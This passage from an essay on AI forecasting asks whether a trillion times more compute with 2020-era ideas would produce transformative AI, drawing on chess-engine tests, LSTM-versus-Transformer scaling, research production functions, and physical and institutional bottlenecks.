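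The second test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (hippke, 2021), used Rebel 6, a strong chess program from the 1990s. Chess programs have Elo ratings, and a program rated 200 points above its opponent scores about 76% against it. Rebel was rated 2,415 on a 1994 computer and Stockfish 13 was rated 3,630 on a modern one, a gap of 1,215 points. With about 200 times more compute than it originally had, Rebel played 1,911 games against Stockfish, drew 18 and lost the rest. From these results, hippke estimated that Rebel's rating had risen to 2,689, so compute alone had closed 274 points, or 23%, of the gap.

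Compute closed a larger share of the gap between old and new chess engines over a shorter period. Giving the 2013 version of Stockfish eight times more compute closed about half of its gap with the 2021 version. The share falls over time because each doubling of compute adds less than the one before. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, hippke put the gain at about 300 points per doubling on a very slow computer and about 30 after ten doublings.

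Rebel gained 274 points from between seven and eight doublings of compute, or about 36 points per doubling. At that rate, it would need about 34 doublings, or 10^10 times its original compute, to close the whole gap. The true figure must be higher because each doubling adds less than the last, but it could still be below a trillion. So a 1990s chess program with a trillion times more compute could plausibly match a modern program on an ordinary modern computer.

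That mildly supports the counterfactual, but chess suits brute force unusually well. The rules are exact, and Rebel could already search through moves and score the results. One participant in the discussion warned that people choose chess for these comparisons because its programs have improved slowly and steadily. In other fields, a single paper can reduce the computation needed by 20 orders of magnitude.

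### Old and new language models

Some newer ideas are useful only with plenty of compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives a large example, based on a comparison of LSTMs and Transformers. An LSTM, a standard language model design before 2017, reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read. A Transformer, the design behind GPT-3 and most later language models, can refer directly to any earlier token.

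To reach one level of loss, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a lower level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated that language-model training had become 3,360 times more efficient since the LSTM era. They divided this into three factors:

- 352 from replacing LSTMs with early Transformers
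- 3.7 from choosing a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text
- 2.6 from the other improvements they included

The first two improvements help more as compute grows, while the others seem to help by about the same factor at any scale. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several refinements made since 2017 from their Transformer, it performed worse but still improved with compute at almost the same rate.

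This makes it hard to say how fast ideas have improved. If developers add one refinement that doubles efficiency and then only increase compute each year, their Transformers appear to get 63% more efficient every year compared with an LSTM, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute grows 4.1-fold a year, which implies that the LSTM's disadvantage grows about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. If that continued, giving an LSTM a trillion times more compute would help only about as much as giving a Transformer 100 million to a billion times more.

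The choice of year at which to freeze ideas therefore matters more as compute increases. The year 2020 is a fairly favourable choice, because researchers already had the Transformer. They published the better balance between model size and the amount of training text in 2022, which is within the few years of experimenting that Cotra and Davidson allow. But someone may still discover a design that beats the Transformer by as much as the Transformer beats the LSTM. If so, 2020 ideas would be a much greater handicap at 10^35 FLOP than in any experiment so far.

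These estimates extrapolate a very long way. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and researchers have put much less effort into finding the best way to scale up LSTMs. But there is other evidence that the value of an idea can depend on scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory and helps very little in small models but a great deal in large ones. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a manageable range, helps at every size.

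Better data may have mattered more than better model designs. For *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author trained models with different combinations of publicly available designs and text collections from 2019 to 2025, then tested them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. With 10^19 FLOP, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text had the same effect as using 12 times more compute. Replacing the 2019 design with the 2025 one had the same effect as using 3.7 times more compute.

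Much of the newer text came from the same web crawl and was better mainly because people had filtered it better. A forecaster who freezes both ideas and data at 2020 would lose most of that gain, though the gain may be smaller for large models, which have more room for text of mixed quality. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* also suggests that newer designs mattered mainly because they made large training runs possible. Very large networks can become unstable or run out of memory. Kokotajlo's Compute Fairy supplies memory, but researchers would still have to learn how to keep a network of 10^17 parameters stable.

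### The same argument in earlier decades

Joe Carlsmith asked whether Kokotajlo's argument would have made people overconfident in the past. Someone in 1990 could also have imagined having a trillion times more compute, described several ambitious projects and found it hard to believe that all of them would fail.

Kokotajlo replied that his method would have done fine, because before about 2015 there were no scaling trends to extrapolate. AI experts in 2010 who read a description of Amp(GPT-7) would have doubted that it could write grammatical English, and might not have understood why its size mattered. The 2020s were also the first decade in which the largest networks would approach the size of a human brain. He accepted that Neuromorph and Skunkworks did poorly on Carlsmith's test, since people could have proposed projects like these in earlier eras. He thought they added only a little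 to his probability.

This is a good defence of the part of his argument that relies on measured trends, but not of earlier arguments that relied only on comparing computers with brains. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used such a comparison in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010. In 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method to predict the late 2020s, which is close to many current forecasts. The 2010 date was clearly wrong, but the other two may turn out to be about right.

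A trillion times the compute used to train the 1989 digit reader is about 6×10^22 FLOP, a little less than AlphaStar used. By 2020, researchers had passed that amount, and they also had thirty more years of ideas and the text on the web, but they had not built transformative AI. Someone who said in 1989 that a trillion times more compute would probably be enough would have been wrong.

The last trillion-fold increase in compute did not produce transformative AI, but this is weak evidence about the next one. Cotra and Kokotajlo both already assume that 10^23 FLOP was not enough, so further proof of that shouldn't change their forecasts. The failure is a reason to distrust the feeling that a trillion times more of anything must be enough. But the same growth took AI from reading postcodes to GPT-3, and I doubt that many people in 1989 would have predicted that.

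A related objection applies to Cotra's biological estimates. David Schneider-Joseph, whose comment appears in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, noticed that Cotra judged how efficient AI would be compared with a brain partly by comparing other human inventions with their natural counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys. Most of these comparisons would have given much the same answer twenty years earlier or later, so we can't learn much from them about what was special about the methods of 2020. However, this affects only part of the calculation, because Cotra estimated the number of training examples from the behaviour of actual networks, which nobody could have done in 2000.

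### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for compute is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that researchers repeatedly try to build their own knowledge of a subject into AI, which helps at first, but that general methods that can use more computation eventually do much better. In chess, deep search beat programs that relied more on human understanding of the game. In Go, search combined with learning from self-play did the same. In speech recognition and computer vision, statistical methods and then neural networks similarly displaced hand-designed rules and features.

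Sutton's examples make it more plausible that large networks could learn things nobody knows how to program. But they do not show that compute is enough without new ideas, because somebody had to invent the general methods. The LSTM is also a general method that learns from data, but it benefits much less from extra compute than the Transformer does. People also remember the methods that succeeded. Researchers have tried many other general methods, and there is no list of those that stayed disappointing as computers got faster.

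*Measuring hardware overhang* summarises Sutton as saying that clever algorithms contribute a factor of two or less, while compute contributes orders of magnitude. If that is what Sutton meant, the chess experiments contradict it. A more defensible version of his claim is that the best ideas are often those that let people use more compute. In that case, past progress can't be neatly divided between algorithms and compute.

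### Growth since 2020

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called the years from about 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and he expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). If he is right, the years since 2020 are the closest we have to a period in which compute grew without new ideas.

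Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but measured growth has since been 10.7-fold a year. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander breaks down this gap. Physical compute grew 3.6-fold a year, which matches the forecast for effective compute only by coincidence. Methods became 3.0 times more efficient each year, when the forecasters had expected about 1.3 times. The error about methods accounts for roughly three-quarters of the total error, measured in orders of magnitude.

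Cotra had warned that this was the part of the forecast she had researched least. Her main evidence was that the compute needed to reach a fixed score in image recognition had halved every 16 months, meaning efficiency grew about 1.7-fold a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't directly work on a task that no system can do yet. Later research found that efficiency improves much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and the image-recognition score was an easy target. Her estimate would have been too low even without the downward adjustment.

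At 10.7-fold a year, six years of growth multiply effective compute by

10.7^6 ≈ 1.5 million,

or a little over six orders of magnitude. That is half of the imagined twelve. At the expected rate, it would have been just over three.

Other estimates of growth give quite different totals. Alexander took the measurements from John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* (2025), a report card on Davidson's model. The report card itself gives an expected rate of about 2.5-fold and a measured rate of about 12-fold. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses that better software, including better data, now reduces the compute needed about tenfold a year.

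| Yearly growth in effective compute | Over six years |
|---|---|
| 2.5 (expected, according to Crox) | 240 |
| 3.6 (expected, according to Alexander) | 2,200 |
| 10.7 (measured, according to Alexander) | 1.5 million |
| 12 (measured, according to Crox) | 3 million |
| 15 (Epoch AI's fivefold compute, threefold software) | 11 million |
| 50 (Epoch AI's fivefold compute, Ho's tenfold software) | 16 billion |

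Ho is very unsure about the tenfold figure and gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. If those rates had applied since 2020, effective compute would have grown by six to fourteen orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, developers would already have had more than the trillionfold increase.

Physical compute is much easier to measure. Epoch AI estimates that it has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020, which is four of the twelve orders of magnitude. Grok 4 used only about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3, but GPT-3 was exceptionally large for its time, and outsiders often don't know how much newer models used.

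### What the growth bought

GPT-3 could write fluent paragraphs but was unreliable at almost any task with several steps. By early 2026, AI systems could do many tasks that take people hours, and Alexander reported that they were close to managing tasks that take a day. By December, they could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Claude had also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities had certified the proof as correct.

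About six orders of magnitude of effective compute have brought an enormous improvement, which is strong evidence against Yudkowsky's suspicion in 2021 that GPT-style networks would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3. It also makes Kokotajlo's 20% chance that the scaling trends would break look somewhat too high, at least for the first half of the distance to 10^35 FLOP. But the added compute has not yet produced transformative AI, and the world economy is still not doubling every two and a half years. This record is consistent with both a 50% and an 80% chance of transformative AI at 10^35 FLOP.

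People disagree about how much credit Cotra deserves for her forecast. Alexander thinks most of the structure was right, and that correcting one or two growth rates would have made the forecast look very good today. One critic of the review thinks this is too generous. When a rough estimate has five factors, each wrong by about a factor of two, the errors partly cancel and the answer is typically wrong by less than a factor of five. But if one factor is wildly wrong because nobody understands it, estimating the others carefully doesn't help. The critic thinks the training requirement is such a factor.

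I think the record supports Alexander on the growth rates but doesn't settle the critic's main point. The measured error is in how fast people approached the amount of compute needed to train transformative AI. Nobody has measured that amount itself, because nobody has yet trained a transformative system. The corrected model now gives dates similar to other current forecasts, but this doesn't test it much, since those forecasts could all be wrong in the same way.

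Crox's correction for faster growth moved Davidson's date for full automation from about 2040 to late 2034. To get to about 2030, Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10^36 to 2×10^32 effective FLOP, based on a guess that AI systems in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP, so a system that could do 2.5% must already be fairly close to full automation. If Crox is right, 10^35 FLOP would be far more than enough. But the 2.5% guess is hard to check, and Davidson estimated the six orders of magnitude rather than measuring them.

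### Whether reasoning models were a new idea

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first of its reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning and let them use more compute on harder questions. Since then, the best score on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for the best score among models without this kind of reasoning.

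More than half of the recent improvement may depend on something that did not exist in 2020. One critic of Alexander's review argued that Yudkowsky had expected just this sort of discovery to upset Cotra's forecast. GPT-5 probably used at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas earlier models in the series had used about 100 times as much as the one before. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built its main models on the same base, GPT-4o, for 18 months. The improvement in that time came from further training of that base, largely by reinforcement learning.

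Alexander calls the change a kink in the trend rather than a new paradigm. Gundlach and colleagues quote an estimate that supports this view, in which moving to reasoning models helps about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. That is roughly one year of growth in effective compute, and one of the twelve orders of magnitude. The comparison of 14 points with 6 probably also exaggerates the difference, because developers now put most of their effort into reasoning models, which is part of the reason the others have fallen behind.

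I also doubt that freezing ideas at 2020 would have ruled out reasoning models, even though they are a new idea. Reinforcement learning was decades old by then, and in 2021 Kokotajlo was already imagining a model that made plans and wrote notes to itself. Researchers with 10^35 FLOP and a few years to experiment would very likely have tried rewarding a language model for reaching correct answers. In 2020 they lacked a language model good enough for this to work, and more compute would have given them one.

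### Why the record cannot isolate compute

The broader difficulty is that other inputs to AI progress grew at the same time as compute. In Epoch AI's recent figures, a capability index rises by roughly 14 points a year while training compute grows by roughly 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Several explanations of the rise in capability fit these figures equally well.

| Points per tenfold increase in compute | Points a year from everything else | Points from twelve orders of magnitude of compute alone |
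|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 240 |
| 10 | 7 | 120 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 60 |

The last column is the relevant one for the counterfactual, and its values differ by a factor of four. They also all assume that each tenfold increase in compute keeps adding the same number of points. More years of the same trends would not help researchers choose between these values. To choose, they have to compare models that used different amounts of compute in the same year, or the same amount in different years.

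Those comparisons also have problems. Laboratories with more money can afford more chips, better data and more researchers, so compute may not be the only reason their larger models are better. One of Ho's own earlier estimates assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could have made the measured rate of progress much too high or too low.

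Some of the apparent progress in methods is also actually due to compute. Developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. In an early example, a distilled model kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took only 3% as much compute to train. A researcher who compares the small model with an older one that took the same compute to train will see a large gain in efficiency, but this comparison leaves out the compute used to train the larger model.

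Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that effective compute, measured against the Transformers of 2020, may have grown by less than the six orders of magnitude calculated above. If methods improved threefold each year, models in 2023 should have been about 27 times more efficient than in 2020. But they estimate that a better balance of model size and training text, together with all the smaller improvements, raised efficiency only about 10-fold, and some of those improvements came before 2020. Most of the rest of their 3,360-fold total came from replacing LSTMs, which leading developers had already done. Their total leaves out better data and reinforcement learning, though, and these may have made up the difference.

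Christiano's two-way test would settle much of this. The half that holds compute fixed is fairly easy. Epoch AI compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a 2025 model from OpenAI that took about the same compute to train and does far better on a broad test of knowledge. From this and other GPT models, it estimates that efficiency improved twofold to fivefold a year. The other half would mean training a model on 5×10^26 FLOP with the methods and text of 2020. No laboratory has a commercial reason to spend that much on a model it expects to be worse than the ones it sells.

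## What would stay scarce, and what else would change

If computing power became a trillion times more plentiful, people would use it for far more than one huge training run. AI researchers would run more experiments, engineers would simulate more designs, and attackers would guess more passwords. The results are hard to foresee because they depend on everything that stayed scarce. Some of the changes would also alter conditions that forecasters mean to hold fixed.

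### The same researchers with more compute

Economists often use a constant-elasticity production function to describe how two inputs combine. If research output Y comes from labour L and compute C, with equal weights, the function is

Y = (½ L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ C^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

The elasticity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose L and C both start at 1, so that Y is also 1, and then C grows while L stays the same. If σ is below 1, the exponent on C is negative, so the compute term shrinks towards zero as C grows, and output can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)). If σ is 1 or more, output has no limit. (At exactly 1, economists use the square root of L × C, which the formula approaches as σ nears 1.)

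| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the compute | With a trillion times | With infinite compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 2 |
| 2/3 | 3.3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5/6 | 6 | 31 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 million | no limit |
| 2.58 | 35 | 300 billion | no limit |

The first row describes a team that needs a day to design each experiment and a day to run it. If running it takes no time, the team completes twice as many experiments, and an even faster computer makes no difference.

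Equal weights are fairly close to the split at OpenAI, which reportedly spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024. Weighting the inputs by those amounts raises the ceiling from 2 to 2.4 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 4 to 5.9 at an elasticity of 2/3.

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson applies the same function to the opposite case, in which AI supplies ever more research labour while compute stays fixed. One of his examples has an elasticity of 5/6, and the ceiling of 32 applies there too because the function treats the two inputs alike.

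One critic of such ceilings imagines that AI companies keep all their present staff but have only a man with an abacus as their computer. If they applied the function with an elasticity of 2/3, they would conclude that modern chips could make their research only four times faster, which is absurd. So a single elasticity can't hold over every range of compute. There could still be a ceiling above today's level, because researchers with a trillion times today's compute, unlike those with an abacus, might have more than they could use. The compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude in the 13 years to 2025, so even that record covers only two-thirds of the twelve orders of magnitude in question.

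### Two estimates of the elasticity

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace people with compute should buy much more compute per employee. The estimate, from 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, was 2.58, which means compute and labour are very good substitutes.

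Whitfill and Wu then instead measured compute by the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models, because researchers may need larger experiments to learn anything useful as models grow. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra experiments are useless without extra people.

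The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while experiments near the frontier became more expensive. Laboratories spent a growing share of their money on compute. This suggests that they were using it in place of people if what they were buying was getting cheaper, but that they could not do without it if what they were buying was getting more expensive.

The first estimate implies that a trillion times more compute would multiply research effort by about 300 billion, while the second implies that it would add almost nothing. On the second view, if developers also used a trillion times more compute to train their largest models, they could run no more frontier experiments than before.

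Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. The first estimate uses better data, but it should not have changed so much when they accounted for the size of training runs.

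*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running AI agents and for training as separate possible bottlenecks, alongside human labour and data. Unlimited compute would remove the first three, but human labour and data would remain possible bottlenecks.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) works out how far people would then hold research back. It treats research as a range of tasks, of which AI can do a share α and only people can do the rest. If the elasticity between tasks is below 1, research capacity with unlimited compute is

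L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ)).

With an elasticity of 0.5, if AI can do half the tasks, the limit is four times what people achieve alone, because they can put twice as much effort into the remaining half and the other half no longer takes any time. The limit is 100 times if AI can do 90% of the tasks and 10,000 times if it can do 99%. As α approaches 1, the limit disappears. If two forecasters disagree only about whether AI could do 90% or 99% of research tasks, their estimates of what unlimited compute could do for research would therefore differ a hundredfold.

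### What laboratories reported in late 2026

AI already does much of the work in AI research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work in its research organisation. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. People still did almost all the high-level planning, and they had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

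The agents' abilities were also uneven. Udinmwen (2026) reports OpenAI's figures from November in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models.

OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks. It also calls compute "another gating factor", which may matter more as other limits ease. An episode in August gives some support for this. New security rules restricted work on OpenAI's Astra models, and the chips allocated to training and experiments with them fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other work onto about 85% of the freed chips. They evidently had plenty of uses for spare compute, though the amount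 freed was tiny compared with a trillionfold increase.

Google DeepMind's October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it. In late November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He meant that AI helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. The two accounts differ, but both could be right if AI's help had become important without yet speeding up the whole process, or if the situation changed during the autumn.

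The highest estimate is for Anthropic, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied with unusual access to internal information. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's conclusions that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

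With an elasticity of 0.5, the production function reaches its ceiling at a doubling, but a doubling could equally be an early point on a curve with no ceiling. METR observed that returns were not diminishing much, which favours the second possibility. But laboratories have also been adding compute, so their recent progress doesn't show what AI labour would do alone, or what more compute would do with the same staff.

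### When the researchers run on compute

If AI could do everything a human AI researcher does, labour would no longer be a separate limit. In Whitfill and Wu's model, running one such AI takes a fixed amount of compute at first, so a laboratory's research labour is its human researchers plus the AI copies it can run. A trillion times more compute then means about a trillion times more of both labour and experiments. Because both inputs grow by about the same factor, research effort does too, whatever the elasticity.

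Progress would speed up by less than the increase in research effort, because a trillion researchers would often duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. Whitfill and Wu account for this by raising research effort to a power λ, which is at most 1. If λ is 0.5, a trillion times more effort makes progress a million times faster, until good ideas become harder to find.

新智元's *谷歌官宣3万字路线图* (2026), a Chinese news report on the paper by Genewein and colleagues, describes a slower version of the same process. A thousand human-level AIs that multiply tenfold every year become 100 million in five years. Together they could amount to a superintelligence, even if no single one surpassed a person. With unlimited computing power, the first human-level AI could have a trillion copies almost at once. Davidson expected a smaller effect without unlimited compute. In the Open Philanthropy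 report, he estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would still increase the effort going into better AI software more than tenfold, and would lead to superintelligence in less than a year.

All this assumes that somebody has already built an AI that can replace human researchers. If 10^35 FLOP were enough to build one, research would probably speed up so much that the assumption that ideas stay fixed would soon be irrelevant. If the best available AI could do only half of researchers' tasks, the same compute might make research just a few times faster. Current systems are some way from fully replacing researchers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) reports that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents produced when asked to do open-ended AI research.

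### Experiments, robots and institutions

Outside AI research, an AI that thinks faster often still has to wait for something physical, such as an experiment. One 2026 test asks AI agents to work out the properties of an unknown material, using a simulator of heat flow, the results of one heating experiment and permission to run four more. Sometimes the simulator is too coarse, which more compute can fix. Sometimes it leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint or heat escaping through the sides, and running it at a finer resolution only gives a more precise wrong answer. The agent has to notice that the simulator and the measurements disagree. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 did this reliably at their default settings, while Claude 5.5 models did it only at their highest reasoning settings. Extra compute can therefore help an AI learn more from a few measurements, but getting those measurements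 still requires physical experiments.

Robots can do a lot of their practice in simulation. OpenAI's Dactyl, a system for controlling a robot hand, learned to handle objects entirely this way. Its designers randomly varied the simulated physics so that it would learn to adapt, and it could then control a real hand after a few seconds of adjustment. This works if the real world falls within the range of the simulations. But faster computers don't supply the factories, metal or motors needed to make the hand.

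Kording and Marinescu (2025), in *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, apply a constant-elasticity function to the whole economy, separating intelligence, which can grow as fast as computing does, from physical capital and labour, which can't. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, unlimited intelligence would at most double output. That equals only two and a half years of growth at the rate Cotra calls transformative. Growth could continue at that rate only if AI also made the physical side of the economy expand much faster, for example by designing robots that build more robots.

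Kapoor and colleagues regard AI as transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that how fast society is transformed will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Two of them set out this view at length in the 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which presents it as a median outcome and doesn't give probabilities.

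Their main example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs very quickly, but clinical trials take years, because of regulation and because untested drugs can harm people. Suppose a new drug takes ten years to reach patients, seven of them in trials. If AI did all the other work instantly, the process would still take seven years. Making it ten times faster would also require shortening the trials to one year.

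The usual reply is that a sufficiently capable AI would speed up the trials too. It could predict which drugs will fail before anyone tests them, find suitable patients and design trials that need fewer of them. New companies built around AI could also replace older ones that were slow to reorganise. Many heads of AI companies expect something like this, and some predict a century of progress in a few years. Kapoor and colleagues accept part of the reply. They think identifying a bottleneck should be the start of the analysis, and they want to know how far simulations could replace tests and how regulators could change.

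People still disagree about how often a lack of ability is what holds AI back. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and resistance to self-driving cars even though they are safer than human drivers. More capable AI would not remove these obstacles unless it also changed the minds of the people responsible for them. But such obstacles seldom block every use of a technology in every country. They are a strong reason to doubt that the economy would be transformed within a year or two of a successful training run, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it would happen at all.

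### Codes, efficient methods and energy

A trillionfold speed-up would remove about 40 bits of security from any code that an attacker breaks by trying keys. A random twelve-character password has about 79 bits. If a website has protected its passwords poorly, one graphics card can make roughly ten billion guesses a second, so trying every possibility would take more than a million years. With the speed-up, it would take less than a minute. The 2048-bit RSA keys that protected most websites in 2016 are usually rated at 112 bits. The speed-up would have reduced that to the equivalent of 72, which a well-funded attacker could break.

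Users could switch to longer keys, which require little extra computation. But in Kokotajlo's scenario the speed-up arrives without warning, and banks, governments and AI laboratories would have to replace a lot of software quickly. Messages already recorded would stay exposed. With infinite compute, longer keys would not help.

Abundant compute would also change which ideas people look for. Developers worked on multi-query attention and distillation because memory and chips were expensive. If both had been practically free since 2016, far fewer people would have worked on these methods, and some of the threefold yearly improvement in efficiency might never have happened. But researchers could also have tested ideas at scales nobody could afford, and might have found methods that are still unknown. A world with a trillion times more compute from 2016 would therefore not have had the same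 ideas by 2020.

Today's chips do roughly 10^12 FLOP per joule, so a training run of 10^35 FLOP would take 10^23 joules. The world uses about 6×10^20 joules a year, so the run would take about 170 years' worth of the world's energy use. A civilisation that could supply that much energy within a year would already have gone through a change much larger than the industrial revolution, with or without AI.

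Better chips could reduce this enormously, but not by a factor of a trillion. A chip a trillion times more efficient than today's would use 10^−24 joules per FLOP. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at room temperature takes about 3,000 times as much. If one FLOP needs a few hundred erasures, the best possible conventional chip would do about 10^18 FLOP per joule, and 10^35 FLOP would take about as much energy as the world's electricity use for eight hours. So the training run is physically possible, but not on conventional computers running a trillion times faster on the same power.

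### What a forecaster can leave out

A forecaster who only wants to know whether 10^35 FLOP would be enough can ignore most of this. They can imagine that a single laboratory has the magic computer, that it needs no electricity, and that everyone else's machines stay the same, so encryption remains secure and the price of energy doesn't change. These assumptions are legitimate because they don't affect whether the training run would work. But the answer then applies only to that training run, and a forecaster who wants to know what would happen to the world has to account for the trials, factories and regulators too.

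In Kokotajlo's scenario, everyone gets the compute and the question is what happens within a few years, so the side effects are harder to dismiss. Some would be transformative on their own. A trillion times more compute would give a weather model a grid about 1,000 times finer, with points every ten metres instead of every ten kilometres. If such simulations changed the world as much as AI did, a forecaster would have to decide how much of the change to attribute to AI.

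It is riskier to leave out things the training itself depends on, such as suitable data, a way to recognise success and time for researchers to learn to use the new machines. A forecaster may assume them, as Cotra and Davidson partly do, but the result is then a conditional probability. Someone who gives an 80% chance of success if the right data and tests exist, and a 70% chance that they would exist, should give a 56% chance of success by this route.

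Ideas are the hardest thing to hold fixed, and they matter most for predicting when transformative AI will arrive. If effective compute passes 10^35 FLOP around 2031, as recent growth suggests, the training run will use only about 10^30 physical FLOP, which would take less than 1% of the world's yearly electricity use at the efficiency of today's chips. About five of the twelve orders of magnitude will have come from better ideas, which will have made methods more than 100,000 times as efficient as those of 2020. An estimate of what 2020 methods could do with 10^35 FLOP therefore helps predict the arrival date only if those ideas work like extra compute for the tasks that matter.
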